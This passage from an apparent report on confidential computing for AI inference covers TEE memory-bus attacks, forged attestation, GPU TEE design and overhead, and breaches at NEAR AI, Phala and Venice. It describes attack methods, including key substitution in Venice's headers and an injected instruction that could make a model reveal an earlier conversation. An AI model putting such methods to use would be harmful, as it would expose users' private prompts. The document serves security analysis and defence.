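| WireTap, 2025 | Intel server SGX, with DDR4 | An interposer and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Out of scope, no fix |
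| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | An interposer and control of the host | Under $1,000 | Out of scope, no fix |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | A brief visit to install an interposer, and control of the host | $159 in parts | Coordinated disclosure with both companies |

### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker who reads one machine's memory harms the customers whose prompts pass through that machine. A stolen attestation key also endangers customers whose prompts are processed elsewhere, because whoever has the key can sign any report they write, on any computer, and the signature will verify against the manufacturer's certificates.

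Every check in the customer's program then passes. The forged report contains the customer's fresh nonce, current firmware versions, debug mode switched off and the measurement the provider published. It also contains a public key whose matching private key the attacker holds. The program encrypts the prompt to that key and sends it to a computer with no TEE. Auditing the published code doesn't help, because that code may not be running anywhere.

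The attacker still has to receive the request. An outsider would need to divert the connection, but a dishonest provider or gateway already receives the request. The provider would need to extract a key from only one of its servers.

Chuang and colleagues found that attestation for both SGX and TDX on Intel's chips depends on a single Intel-signed program, whose key certifies the keys that sign individual reports. With that key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and produce reports for either technology.

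#### Borrowed GPU evidence

The stolen Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, although the researchers didn't extract a key from an NVIDIA chip. They tested dstack, the toolkit that several smaller AI providers build on, and passed off the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

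Prem binds the GPU's evidence to the CPU's report to prevent this kind of borrowing. But the binding depends on the CPU's report being genuine, and the attacker could now forge that report.

#### One secret shared by many machines

An attacker may not need an attestation key to cause damage far beyond one machine. The Secret blockchain keeps its users' contracts confidential with a master key that every node holds in an SGX enclave (a TEE for a single program). Chuang and colleagues took one node's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Securing Intel's attestation program would not have stopped them, because they took the private key directly from the node's enclave. Any service that gives all its machines the same decryption key takes a similar risk.

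### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD hold that a TEE protects against software attacks, and that those who house the server must keep attackers away from it. *AMD SEV-SNP* assumes in its threat model that whoever hosts the running hardware will not attack the silicon. It defends leaving physical attacks out, arguing that BadRAM, Battering RAM and TEE.fail "confirm rather than refute" that decision.

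That is a fair reading of what the chipmakers promised. An attack outside the stated limits doesn't show that the product fails within them. The limits also have a practical basis, since full replay protection had kept encrypted memory too small for most server work.

The researchers object that customers buy confidential computing to protect data "even from the cloud provider", as De Meulemeester and colleagues put it, and the provider has physical access to the servers. They list threats from technicians and contractors with access to the racks, from tampering during delivery, and from governments that can compel access. KU Leuven (2025), the university behind much of this work, adds that an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news article on TEE.fail, criticizes companies large and small for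 exaggerating what TEEs can do.

Chuang and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the chipmakers' assumptions and how people use the chips. Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators take care of physical security, but many applications use them so that nobody has to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

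How much a customer can rely on attestation depends on who owns the server. If the AI provider rents machines from a large cloud company, the provider's staff normally can't open them, and a physical attack would need help from inside the cloud company. If the provider owns the machines, the chipmaker is assuming the honesty of the same company whose promise the customer wants to check. In that case, attestation still helps against remote intruders, such as those Dragos caught copying prompts, and against administrators who can't enter the data centre, but it gives much weaker assurance against the provider itself.

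The chipmakers' boundary around which attacks they exclude is also less fixed than their statements suggest. AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware, and in December 2025 it released updates against another physical attack, which could run an attacker's code on the security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack falls outside the threat model but that AMD decided to provide a defence anyway, and the attestation data includes a field for it. AMD has been willing to patch physical attacks when firmware could defend against them, but firmware can't give the memory encryption freshness.

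### Guarded buildings, known chips and revoked keys

After WireTap, Intel recommended running servers in secure physical environments and using cloud companies with independent physical protection, according to The Hacker News (2025). *TEE Anchor* likewise describes machines in tightly guarded data centres as harder to attack, because someone has to install the interposer on the machine itself. But a normal attestation report identifies the chip and not the building it's in, so a customer who relies on physical security needs separate evidence that the machine is in a guarded data centre.

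Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed TEE.fail, several TEE services began moving to checks that the hardware is in a secure cloud facility. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to give confidential virtual machines this kind of assurance.

A stricter method is to accept only listed processors that are known to be in a secure place. This limits the damage from a stolen key because each key belongs to one chip. A key taken from a server kept elsewhere would fail the check unless that server was on the list. Meta's log of approved chips and Apple's ledger of Google Cloud hardware could both serve as such lists. Apple's rule that some components need two independent roots of trust also helps.

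All these methods shift trust to whoever vouches for the location or compiles the list. If that's the provider, a customer who doubts the provider gains little. A list also can't exclude an approved machine that a technician tampers with later, or one that arrived with an interposer inside.

Manufacturers can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, and clients such as WhatsApp's check AMD's revocation lists. But the manufacturer first has to find out which chip's key leaked. This is difficult because whoever stole the key has no reason to disclose it, and a forged attestation report looks the same as a real one. Revoking a whole generation of processors as a precaution would shut out every honest service that uses them.

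New firmware can sometimes make a stolen key useless. On AMD chips, a key taken from an old firmware version stops working once customers require a newer version, unless the attacker has the root secret. The update doesn't help for long against someone who still has the machine and can repeat a physical attack afterward.

A lasting fix would need encryption that produces a different result each time the same data is written, detects when old data has been substituted for new, and has low enough overhead to protect a terabyte of memory. Chuang and colleagues say this still needs research. Intel has told them that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in its current processors, so the researchers expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

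## How mature confidential computing on GPUs is

The attacks described so far target CPUs and their memory. GPUs gained TEEs much later than CPUs. According to *PipeLLM* (2024), NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode, which NVIDIA released in 2023.

### How a GPU joins a TEE

A GPU can't form a TEE alone. It needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor to send it work. The untrusted host controls the connection between them, so the virtual machine has to check that it is connected to a real GPU running unmodified firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how this works on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

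The GPU begins with secure boot. A small security processor starts from code that NVIDIA permanently built into the chip and checks NVIDIA's signature on each further piece of firmware before running it. This check is necessary because the driver loads some of the firmware through ordinary memory, where the host could alter it.

The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret and derive keys from it for different kinds of traffic (44 keys on an H100). A firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from a protected region that covers most of the GPU's memory. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), confidential mode also disables the hardware debugging port and the performance counters, which could reveal what the chip is working on.

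NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, then signs a certificate for that key with its identity key. A verifier program inside the virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key.

The verifier follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked, then compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. The GPU runs programs only after this check succeeds. The check normally happens once, at startup, so it doesn't delay individual requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

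### The link, the GPU's memory and the other GPUs

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts each prompt and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the ciphertext from there and decrypts it inside its own protected region. Answers travel back the same way.

This encryption is stronger than the kind used for a server's main memory. It includes a counter that changes with every message, so identical messages look different once encrypted, and an old message is rejected if an attacker resends it. An interposer on this link could record traffic but could not replay it, whereas DDRop and Battering RAM can replay data in main memory.

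A newer method would let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly while the hardware encrypts the link. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and their software. NVIDIA designed Blackwell, the generation after Hopper (the H100 and H200), to support it. But Gu and colleagues report that both generations still used bounce buffers as of driver version 590. Linux gained initial support for link encryption in February 2026.

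The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). The memory is still hard to tap because it sits inside the GPU's package rather than on removable modules, so the cheap interposers used against servers wouldn't fit. An attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA doesn't promise to stop sophisticated physical attacks of this kind.

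It is less clear whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that it does. NVIDIA's white paper explains how the GPU encrypts data that enters or leaves it, but mentions keys for encrypting GPU memory only in passing and doesn't specify which generation uses them. Customers who care about this should ask NVIDIA.

Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast interconnect. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches connecting them, to one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, so someone able to tap those connections could read or alter the data passing between GPUs. However, the attestation does cover the switches.

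Blackwell encrypts NVLink in hardware, but software support for this came later than the chips. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user found that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and later confirmed that it worked with driver 590.

NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. An NVIDIA spokesperson called it the first rack-scale TEE, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Most of the public evidence for Rubin's protections is still NVIDIA's own description.

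| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Rubin (NVL72 rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers, with direct access planned | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
| GPU memory | Closed to the host, not encrypted | Closed to the host, encrypted according to one study | Protected, according to NVIDIA |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |
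| Largest protected workload | One GPU, or all eight in a server | Eight GPUs | 72 GPUs |

### Google's TPUs and other AI chips

Google's Private AI Compute runs on TPUs, so confidential AI doesn't depend entirely on NVIDIA. But much less is public about how the TPU itself protects data. No outside analysis appears to have established whether the chip signs its own attestation report, encrypts its memory or protects traffic to other TPUs. NCC Group's review helps customers assess the service as a whole, but not make the comparison in the table above.

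*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) also lists Graphcore's AI chips, called IPUs, among those with TEEs. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) studied a design for IPUs, and *TNPU* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed one for neural processing units, another type of AI chip. Researchers can generally change the hardware of such chips more freely than that of NVIDIA's. These studies show that other designs are possible, but they don't show that customers can rent chips that use them.

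### How much speed confidential mode costs

Published measurements range from almost no slowdown to more than 60%. Much of this spread comes from the software and the workload.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives the most detailed explanation. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, used a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX. They ran each test twice on it, once with confidential mode on and once with it off.

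#### Commands and waiting

Arithmetic on the GPU ran at almost the same speed in confidential mode as in ordinary mode, but sending commands to the GPU took longer because they had to cross an encrypted control channel. Each command took about 3.5 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

Twelve extra microseconds per command matter because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token can need many commands. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled all the commands into one, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer. The fixed delay is also a smaller share of the total time when the GPU handles many requests together, or when a larger model requires more arithmetic per command.

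Confidential mode also slows output by making the GPU wait for each token to reach the CPU before starting on the next. Normally, these two steps overlap. With the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, this wait cut the output of a small model, Qwen3-8B, by 34% to 39% on one GPU. A patched version moved the transfer to a separate worker. In tests of the patched version with a 72-billion-weight model and ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

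#### Traffic between GPUs

When a model is split across several GPUs, they exchange partial results over NVLink. Encrypting this traffic reduced NVLink's raw bandwidth by 11% to 18%, a loss that software patches can't remove. Someone answering a question on NVIDIA's forum had predicted no loss of performance.

How much of that loss reaches the customer depends on the request. The GPUs exchange a lot of data while reading a prompt and much less for each token they generate. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on eight GPUs. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, confidential mode reduced performance by 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but only 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A service that sorts messages into categories would therefore lose more performance than one that drafts reports.

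Overhead can also increase with the number of GPUs. In repeated tests with the longer answers, the loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and four GPUs still delivered 94% of the output of eight. A larger model can therefore have lower overhead than a smaller one if it fits on few GPUs, but higher overhead if it has to be spread across many.

GPUs constantly exchange data during training, and confidential computing made each training step on eight GPUs take 11% to 13% longer. With 8-bit arithmetic, each step took 24% longer because the arithmetic finished sooner and the encrypted traffic took up more of the step.

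#### Loading a model

Confidential mode slows the link between CPU and GPU the most. The link carried 51.6 gigabytes per second in ordinary mode and between 3.5 and about 10 in different tests of confidential mode. At the confidential speeds, a 140-gigabyte model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of less than three. This delay hardly matters if the model then stays on the GPU for weeks, but it is a serious problem for a provider that keeps swapping models in and out to serve many customers from the same hardware.

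#### Results on Hopper and from NVIDIA

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google Cloud for Anonym, a part of Mozilla. With Mistral-7B at ten requests per second, total output was 15% lower in confidential mode and the first token arrived 21.8% later. With the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B at five requests per second, output was 17% lower and the delay grew by 27.8%. (The study itself reports gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential result.)

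The larger model also reached its limit sooner, at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity on similar machines. They did not measure which steps took the extra time, so some of the loss may come from software that a provider could fix.

Schambach and colleagues found a much larger penalty on one H200, the later Hopper chip. With Llama-3.1-8B and prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, confidential computing reduced output by 62.8% for single requests and 35.0% for batches of 64. A small model handling one short request at a time is close to the worst case, because the GPU has little arithmetic to do between commands.

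In earlier research on Hopper GPUs, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) identified traffic between CPU and GPU as an important source of overhead. *PipeLLM* was designed to hide this delay by encrypting data before the GPU needed it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that swapping models took longer in confidential mode.

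In its own test, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B on its B300 system with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but output in the test was 1.0% to 7.5% lower than normal, so 98% describes the better cases. The results still broadly agree with those of Asad and Grunseid.

| Hardware | Model and workload | Loss of output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
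| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H200 | Llama-3.1-8B, batches of 1 to 64 | 62.8% falling to 35.0% | Schambach and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 32 requests at once | Median 1.2% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
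| B300 system, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% | NVIDIA |

None of these benchmarks tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their virtual machine with Secure Boot disabled.

### What outsiders found inside an H100

The main independent analysis, by Gu and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University, first circulated in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some attestation tools. Most of the rest, including the firmware, is closed, and public documents show several of the GPU's security components only as boxes in a diagram. NVIDIA's patents give more detail, but their language is broad enough to cover many possible designs.

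The researchers therefore added monitoring code to the open driver, substituted modified libraries to watch the closed software, and compared what they saw with the patents. This let them follow data along most of the routes between the virtual machine and the GPU.

The researchers tested the firewall by trying to read every control register the host can address, about 4.2 million positions. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero. But 1,042 still returned other values, and without NVIDIA's documentation nobody outside the company can tell what most of them reveal. The researchers asked NVIDIA to explain these values.

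They also found gaps in how the driver and the GPU coordinate:

- The driver encrypts the content of its commands but not the labels and queue positions around them. A malicious host could watch this activity, and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands.
- Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their approximate size.
- When the driver orders the GPU to erase memory, it signs the order, but the signal that erasure has finished is unprotected. A host could tamper with that signal.

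The last gap matters for data retention because erasure is meant to prevent one customer's prompt from remaining on the GPU when the next customer uses it. However, the researchers did not show that a prompt survived, and none of their findings exposed prompt text or model weights. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

The researchers knew least about the route that prompts and weights take. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, handles this traffic in closed-source code. The researchers could see which keys CUDA requested but not everything it did with them, so they could only describe what it ought to encrypt. They marked the security of this route as unknown.

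The analysis is also limited to a single H100. Multi-GPU features were unavailable on the test machine, so the analysis didn't test Blackwell's encrypted NVLink or anything in Rubin. Blackwell has the best performance results, but outsiders have published much less about its security.

#### Flaws disclosed since

The most serious successful attacks since then, TEE.fail and DDRop, have come through the CPU. The driver inside a confidential virtual machine holds the keys that encrypt traffic to and from the GPU. On TDX, DDRop lets an attacker read that machine's memory, so the attacker should be able to decrypt the traffic. Gu and colleagues had warned that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection.

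In its white paper, NVIDIA aims to prevent interposers on the GPU link or main memory from leaking data. But the CPU is responsible for protecting main memory, so NVIDIA can't meet that half of its goal by improving the GPU. Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks on main memory from the attacks they undertake to stop.

### What customers can run and rent

The evidence for confidential computing on GPUs is strongest for running a model that fits in one server. A server with eight B200s has about 1.46 terabytes of usable GPU memory, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each with room left for prompts. With patched software and answers of ordinary length, confidential computing reduces performance by a few percent. Training on one server is also practical for anyone who can accept a performance reduction of 10% or more.

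Less evidence is available for services that spread one model over several servers. GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly through their network cards, but confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell blocks this direct exchange. Large providers often use it to process prompts on some machines and generate answers on others. Asad and Grunseid expect that arrangement to be harder in confidential mode but did not measure it. Rubin's larger protected area should help, if it performs as NVIDIA describes.

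Cloud companies have been slower to offer confidential mode than NVIDIA has been to build it. According to *Confidential LLM Inference*, only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s for production use in September 2025, and no cloud offered Blackwell's B100 that way. Wang and colleagues rented the only machine type Google documents for confidential H100s, which has one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights would not fit, so a customer would need a quantized copy or a smaller model.

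Rubin became available on Amazon's cloud on December 1, 2026, according to *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026). Google planned to open its own Rubin machines to customers in Europe in November, according to *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (ServerNews, 2026). A cloud company can rent out the chip without switching on its confidential mode, but the GPU's own attestation report shows whether the mode is on.

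## Operating failures at attested AI services

In November 2026, NEAR AI and Phala, two companies that run AI models on attested hardware, reported break-ins, and a researcher disclosed a flaw in the encryption of a third service, Venice. Nobody has reported an attack on a processor, and the Intel and NVIDIA chips apparently worked as designed, but customers' prompts or answers were still at risk.

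These companies are small. Miller estimates that TEE providers together handle at most 0.5% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They also depend on one another. Venice, a gateway, resells models running on NEAR AI's and Phala's machines. Phala's gateway can forward requests to several other companies, including NEAR AI, according to Phala's *Private Inference*. NEAR AI and Phala both build on the dstack toolkit, so Venice's customers rely on it too.

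### NEAR AI: an intruder inside the TEE

NEAR AI serves its models with SGLang, an open-source program that runs models on users' prompts. SGLang has to read the prompts, so it runs inside the TEE. On November 8, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers, according to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day.

From that server, the intruder reached other systems. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users of Private Chat, a product NEAR AI was already phasing out, along with plan and balance details for some of them. They also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE. Logs exposed the API keys of two other customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or files that users had uploaded.

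On November 8, the intruder could also have watched requests as the first server processed them, including requests sent in confidential mode. NEAR AI doesn't say whether this happened or how many requests the server handled that day.

A customer who checked the attestation that Sunday would probably have found nothing wrong. The hardware measures software when it loads, so an intruder can later run code inside an approved program without changing the hash. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

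#### Two weaknesses in NEAR AI's own setup

NEAR AI's report attributes the break-in to the flaw in SGLang. Miller adds two weaknesses under NEAR AI's control. First, NEAR AI's configuration files never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. Operators are supposed to set one because these functions can give anyone who reaches them control of the program. Second, the company's proxy should have kept outsiders away from these functions, but a bug let an outside request through.

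The two accounts also differ on timing. Miller dates the intrusion to between November 6 and 8, while NEAR AI mentions only November 8 as a day when the intruder could have watched requests. It is therefore unclear whether the intruder could also have watched confidential requests sent on November 6 and 7.

#### The company's response

NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrators' credentials, replaced the agents' access tokens and took Private Chat offline. It installed a fix on all its inference servers, reported the flaw to the SGLang project and carried out a forensic review. It says it now analyzes the security of the serving software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as that of the TEE itself.

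The company notified the users whose account details or agents the intruder had reached. As of November 10, it had not said whether it had contacted people whose requests passed through the affected server, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). It had told users who hadn't heard from it that they didn't need to do anything. It may be hard for a service that keeps no record of requests to identify whose requests a server handled.

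The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI's TEE for some chats with its Leo assistant, so some of the people affected may have used NEAR AI without knowing it. NEAR AI had not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats. It also had not published an identifier for the SGLang flaw or listed the affected versions. Other companies that run SGLang would need that information to check their own servers.

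### Phala: a server in a developer mode

On its product page, Phala calls the privacy of its service "a property of the build, not a promise". It says that it keeps no logs, that prompts stay encrypted as they pass through the host, and that every answer comes with a signed receipt that customers can check against an attestation.

Citing Phala's incident report, Miller writes that the server the intruders breached was running in a bypass mode meant for development. The intruders also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE.

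Miller treats this as one of the breaches that the Dragos study uncovered, but Dragos has not named the companies. He argues that the TEE should have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. This is plausible, but NEAR AI's case shows that the result would still have depended on the software inside the TEE.

An attestation describes the machine that produced it and doesn't show which machines receive customers' requests. If a customer's program requires an attestation from the machine that will decrypt the prompt, it should refuse a server that bypasses the TEE. But most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month before November 11, came through OpenRouter. OpenRouter is a gateway that opens its own connection to the provider, so customers who used it depended on it to check the attestation.

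#### Earlier warnings

Phala had received several warnings about development settings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, reported before the breach that Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode.

In May, Miller found Phala's models running on a development image that let the operator log in remotely. Phala could have closed off that login by switching to the production version of the image, without changing the rest of the configuration, but had not done so when Miller checked.

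A third warning came in August from Juraj Bednar (2026), who wrote a program that encrypts requests to Venice. He examined the route that Venice's encrypted requests take through Phala. The customer's program encrypts the prompt for a gateway machine in a TEE. The gateway decrypts the prompt and forwards it over another protected connection to the machine with the GPU.

The customer doesn't have to check the second machine directly, because the gateway's measured code requests that machine's attestation and verifies it. A customer who has verified the gateway therefore knows that this check takes place. The gateway also records the result in the signed receipt. Bednar downloaded the second machine's attestation and confirmed that its signature was genuine.

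But he found that the gateway would have sent a prompt even to a machine that failed the check, and recorded the failure in the receipt. The gateway could block such prompts, but this feature was switched off at the address Venice's traffic used, and Venice's system rejected requests to turn it back on. A customer could have learned of the failure only after the prompt was sent.

Bednar listed two other problems that mattered for confidentiality:

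- The gateway's startup script could install a key for logging in with full control of the machine. Whether Phala had installed one was an encrypted secret, so the attestation couldn't settle it.
- Nobody had measured the serving software on the GPU machine, which is where the prompt ends up in readable form. It could have written prompts to a log.

Outsiders had repeatedly found development settings in Phala's live service, Miller in May and Bednar in August. Their findings don't establish what went wrong on the breached server.

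#### Whether OpenRouter removed Phala

OpenRouter has not confirmed that Phala was one of the three providers it removed. Its announcement links to Phala's preliminary incident report, but only in a list of all the security notices it has received from providers, and that list doesn't show which providers were removed.

Miller, citing a post on X, writes that the three were "apparently" Phala and two others. OpenRouter's traffic figures fit this account. Phala's product page, which described the service as "Live on OpenRouter" in late November, gives a count of 648,000 tokens for November 11, a tiny fraction of the usual daily volume. Miller found no traffic after that date, so Phala has very probably stopped serving OpenRouter's customers. The traffic stopped 11 days before OpenRouter announced the removals, but the figures don't show which company ended the arrangement.

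### Venice: a key outside the encryption

Venice offers two kinds of private model. The first runs in a TEE, but Venice receives the request in readable form, according to its *TEE & E2EE Models*. With the second, which Venice calls end-to-end encrypted, the customer's program encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it, and Venice forwards the ciphertext.

The answer must also be encrypted, so the customer's program generates a key pair for the session and sends the public key with the request. The TEE encrypts the answer with that key, and only the customer has the private key needed to decrypt it.

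The public key is in a header, a labelled line sent with the request but outside the encrypted text. The key doesn't have to be secret, but the TEE must be able to verify whose it is. KTibow, a security researcher who traces which companies run the models that AI services resell, reported in November that the format did not protect the TEE against a substituted key.

Miller explains that Venice's server already rewrites this header on every request. An insider at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, could insert their own key and read the answers. KTibow also warned that Venice or Phala could add its own instruction to a request and use the model's answer to recover the earlier conversation, which would expose prompts as well as answers.

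KTibow's finding is about what someone could do and is not evidence that Venice or anyone else has read a customer's conversation. The fault also isn't Venice's alone, since NEAR AI designed the format and Phala still supports it as an older option.

Venice doesn't appear to have replied publicly. On November 25, the day KTibow posted about the flaw on X, Venice was still telling customers in its documentation to send the key in the header and that only the TEE could decrypt their prompts.

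The attestation would have been accurate here too, because the weakness was in a part of the request that Venice handled before it reached the TEE. The relay attacks on attested TLS involved a similar problem. The client verified a real machine but did not securely tie the result to its own connection.

The sample code in Venice's documentation accepts the result of an attestation check by Venice's own server. A note recommends that customers with live applications check the hardware's signed evidence themselves. A customer who copies the sample without following this advice is trusting Venice to report on its own service.

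### What volunteer reviewers found and missed

The basic method of volunteer reviewers such as Miller is to retrieve the attestation evidence and look for any way the company that configures the system could change what runs, or what the software can reach, without the attestation showing the change.

The hermes client program compares the name of the model that answers with the name of the one the customer requested. In May, it detected that a Qwen model was answering requests for one of DeepSeek's models on NEAR AI's service.

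The best example of a near miss comes from reviews by teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI. It has published dozens of these reviews, covering every NEAR AI software image since July. In August, its reviewers noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password. In September, they added that NEAR AI's proxy was the only barrier between those functions and outside requests.

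Teemoon said its audits "recorded the open door", meaning the missing password, but the reviewers did not notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug. The intruder needed both. A missing password can look like a minor fault if the proxy in front of it works, and checking the proxy takes a different kind of testing.

Four volunteer reviews since March missed Venice's flaw, including two by Juraj Bednar. In August, Bednar concluded that Venice could not read its customers' prompts, but that Phala might be able to. KTibow's finding contradicts his conclusion about Venice.

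#### Ratings based on attestation

Miller also maintains a public registry that automatically tests several providers' attestations every day. Miller assigns each service a stage based on these results and a manual review. Stage 0 means that customers still have to trust the operator in some important way. Stage 1 requires, among other things, that the operator has no back door and that customers can see software changes.

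In May, NEAR AI reached Stage 1 for customers who used hermes. The rating covered whether NEAR AI could secretly change its software, but the November break-in exploited flaws in software that NEAR AI had openly approved. A customer who chose NEAR AI for its rating would therefore have been better protected against the company than against an outsider.

The automatic tests had a similar gap. They confirmed that the attestation was fresh and that the signed report contained the TEE's key, but they did not check what happened to the customer's key on its way to the TEE. Of the 22 models listed in May, the only one that passed every test that applied to it was one of Venice's encrypted models. Several others failed because they didn't respond.

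One limitation Miller himself lists is that the registry relied on a verification program from Phala that read signed verdicts from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures.

#### Few professional audits

zkSecurity's audit of dstack, the only professional one Miller knows of, was useful because all three services depend on dstack. But the weaknesses described here were outside dstack, in SGLang, NEAR AI's proxy and settings, the way Phala ran its servers, and a message format.

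It is unclear whether an audit like the one Trail of Bits did of WhatsApp's service would have found the flaws at these smaller companies, but in such an audit paid specialists try to break the whole system, while volunteers read whichever parts they choose.

Miller calls the current approach to auditing ad hoc. Without bug bounties, someone who spends weeks on a review can't expect to be paid for what they find.

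### What an auditor would have needed to examine

In each case, an auditor could have used an attestation to identify which software to examine. The auditor would then have needed other evidence, only some of which outsiders could see.

| Service | What to examine besides the attestation | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI | Passwords on administrative functions, the proxy's handling of outside requests, and what an intruder could reach from one server | The code and configuration files, but not the internal network |
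| Phala | Which servers receive live requests, what mode each one runs in, and who can get into the monitoring tools | Some development settings, but not the full list of servers or the dashboard |
| Venice | Every part of a request that travels outside the encryption, and who can change it | The message format, in public documentation |

For NEAR AI, an auditor would have had to read the configuration and also, with the company's permission, send test requests to the proxy to see whether any reached functions that should be closed to outsiders. For Venice, an auditor could have done most of the work without live tests, by listing the fields in a request and considering what would happen if the gateway changed each one.

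Detecting the problem at Phala would have required more cooperation from the company. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the servers that receive customers' requests with those that pass attestation, and investigate any server that appears only on the first list. SOC 2 auditors already do similar work when they examine access rights and configuration changes. But they would need to know that a developer mode can cancel the protection, and to check every server, because a sample could easily miss the one in the wrong mode.

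An auditor also has to find the customer data that never enters a TEE. At NEAR AI, a review limited to the attested servers would not have covered the account records from a product the company was phasing out or the chat histories from agents on an older system, both of which the intruder is known to have taken.

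## Testing from outside which model is served

Most AI services offer no attestation, so their customers have no hardware evidence of which model is running. The hermes program checks the model name that a service reports, but a dishonest provider could report any name.

Customers always have the service's answers, though, and different models answer differently. A tester can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, then check whether the two sets of answers are similar.

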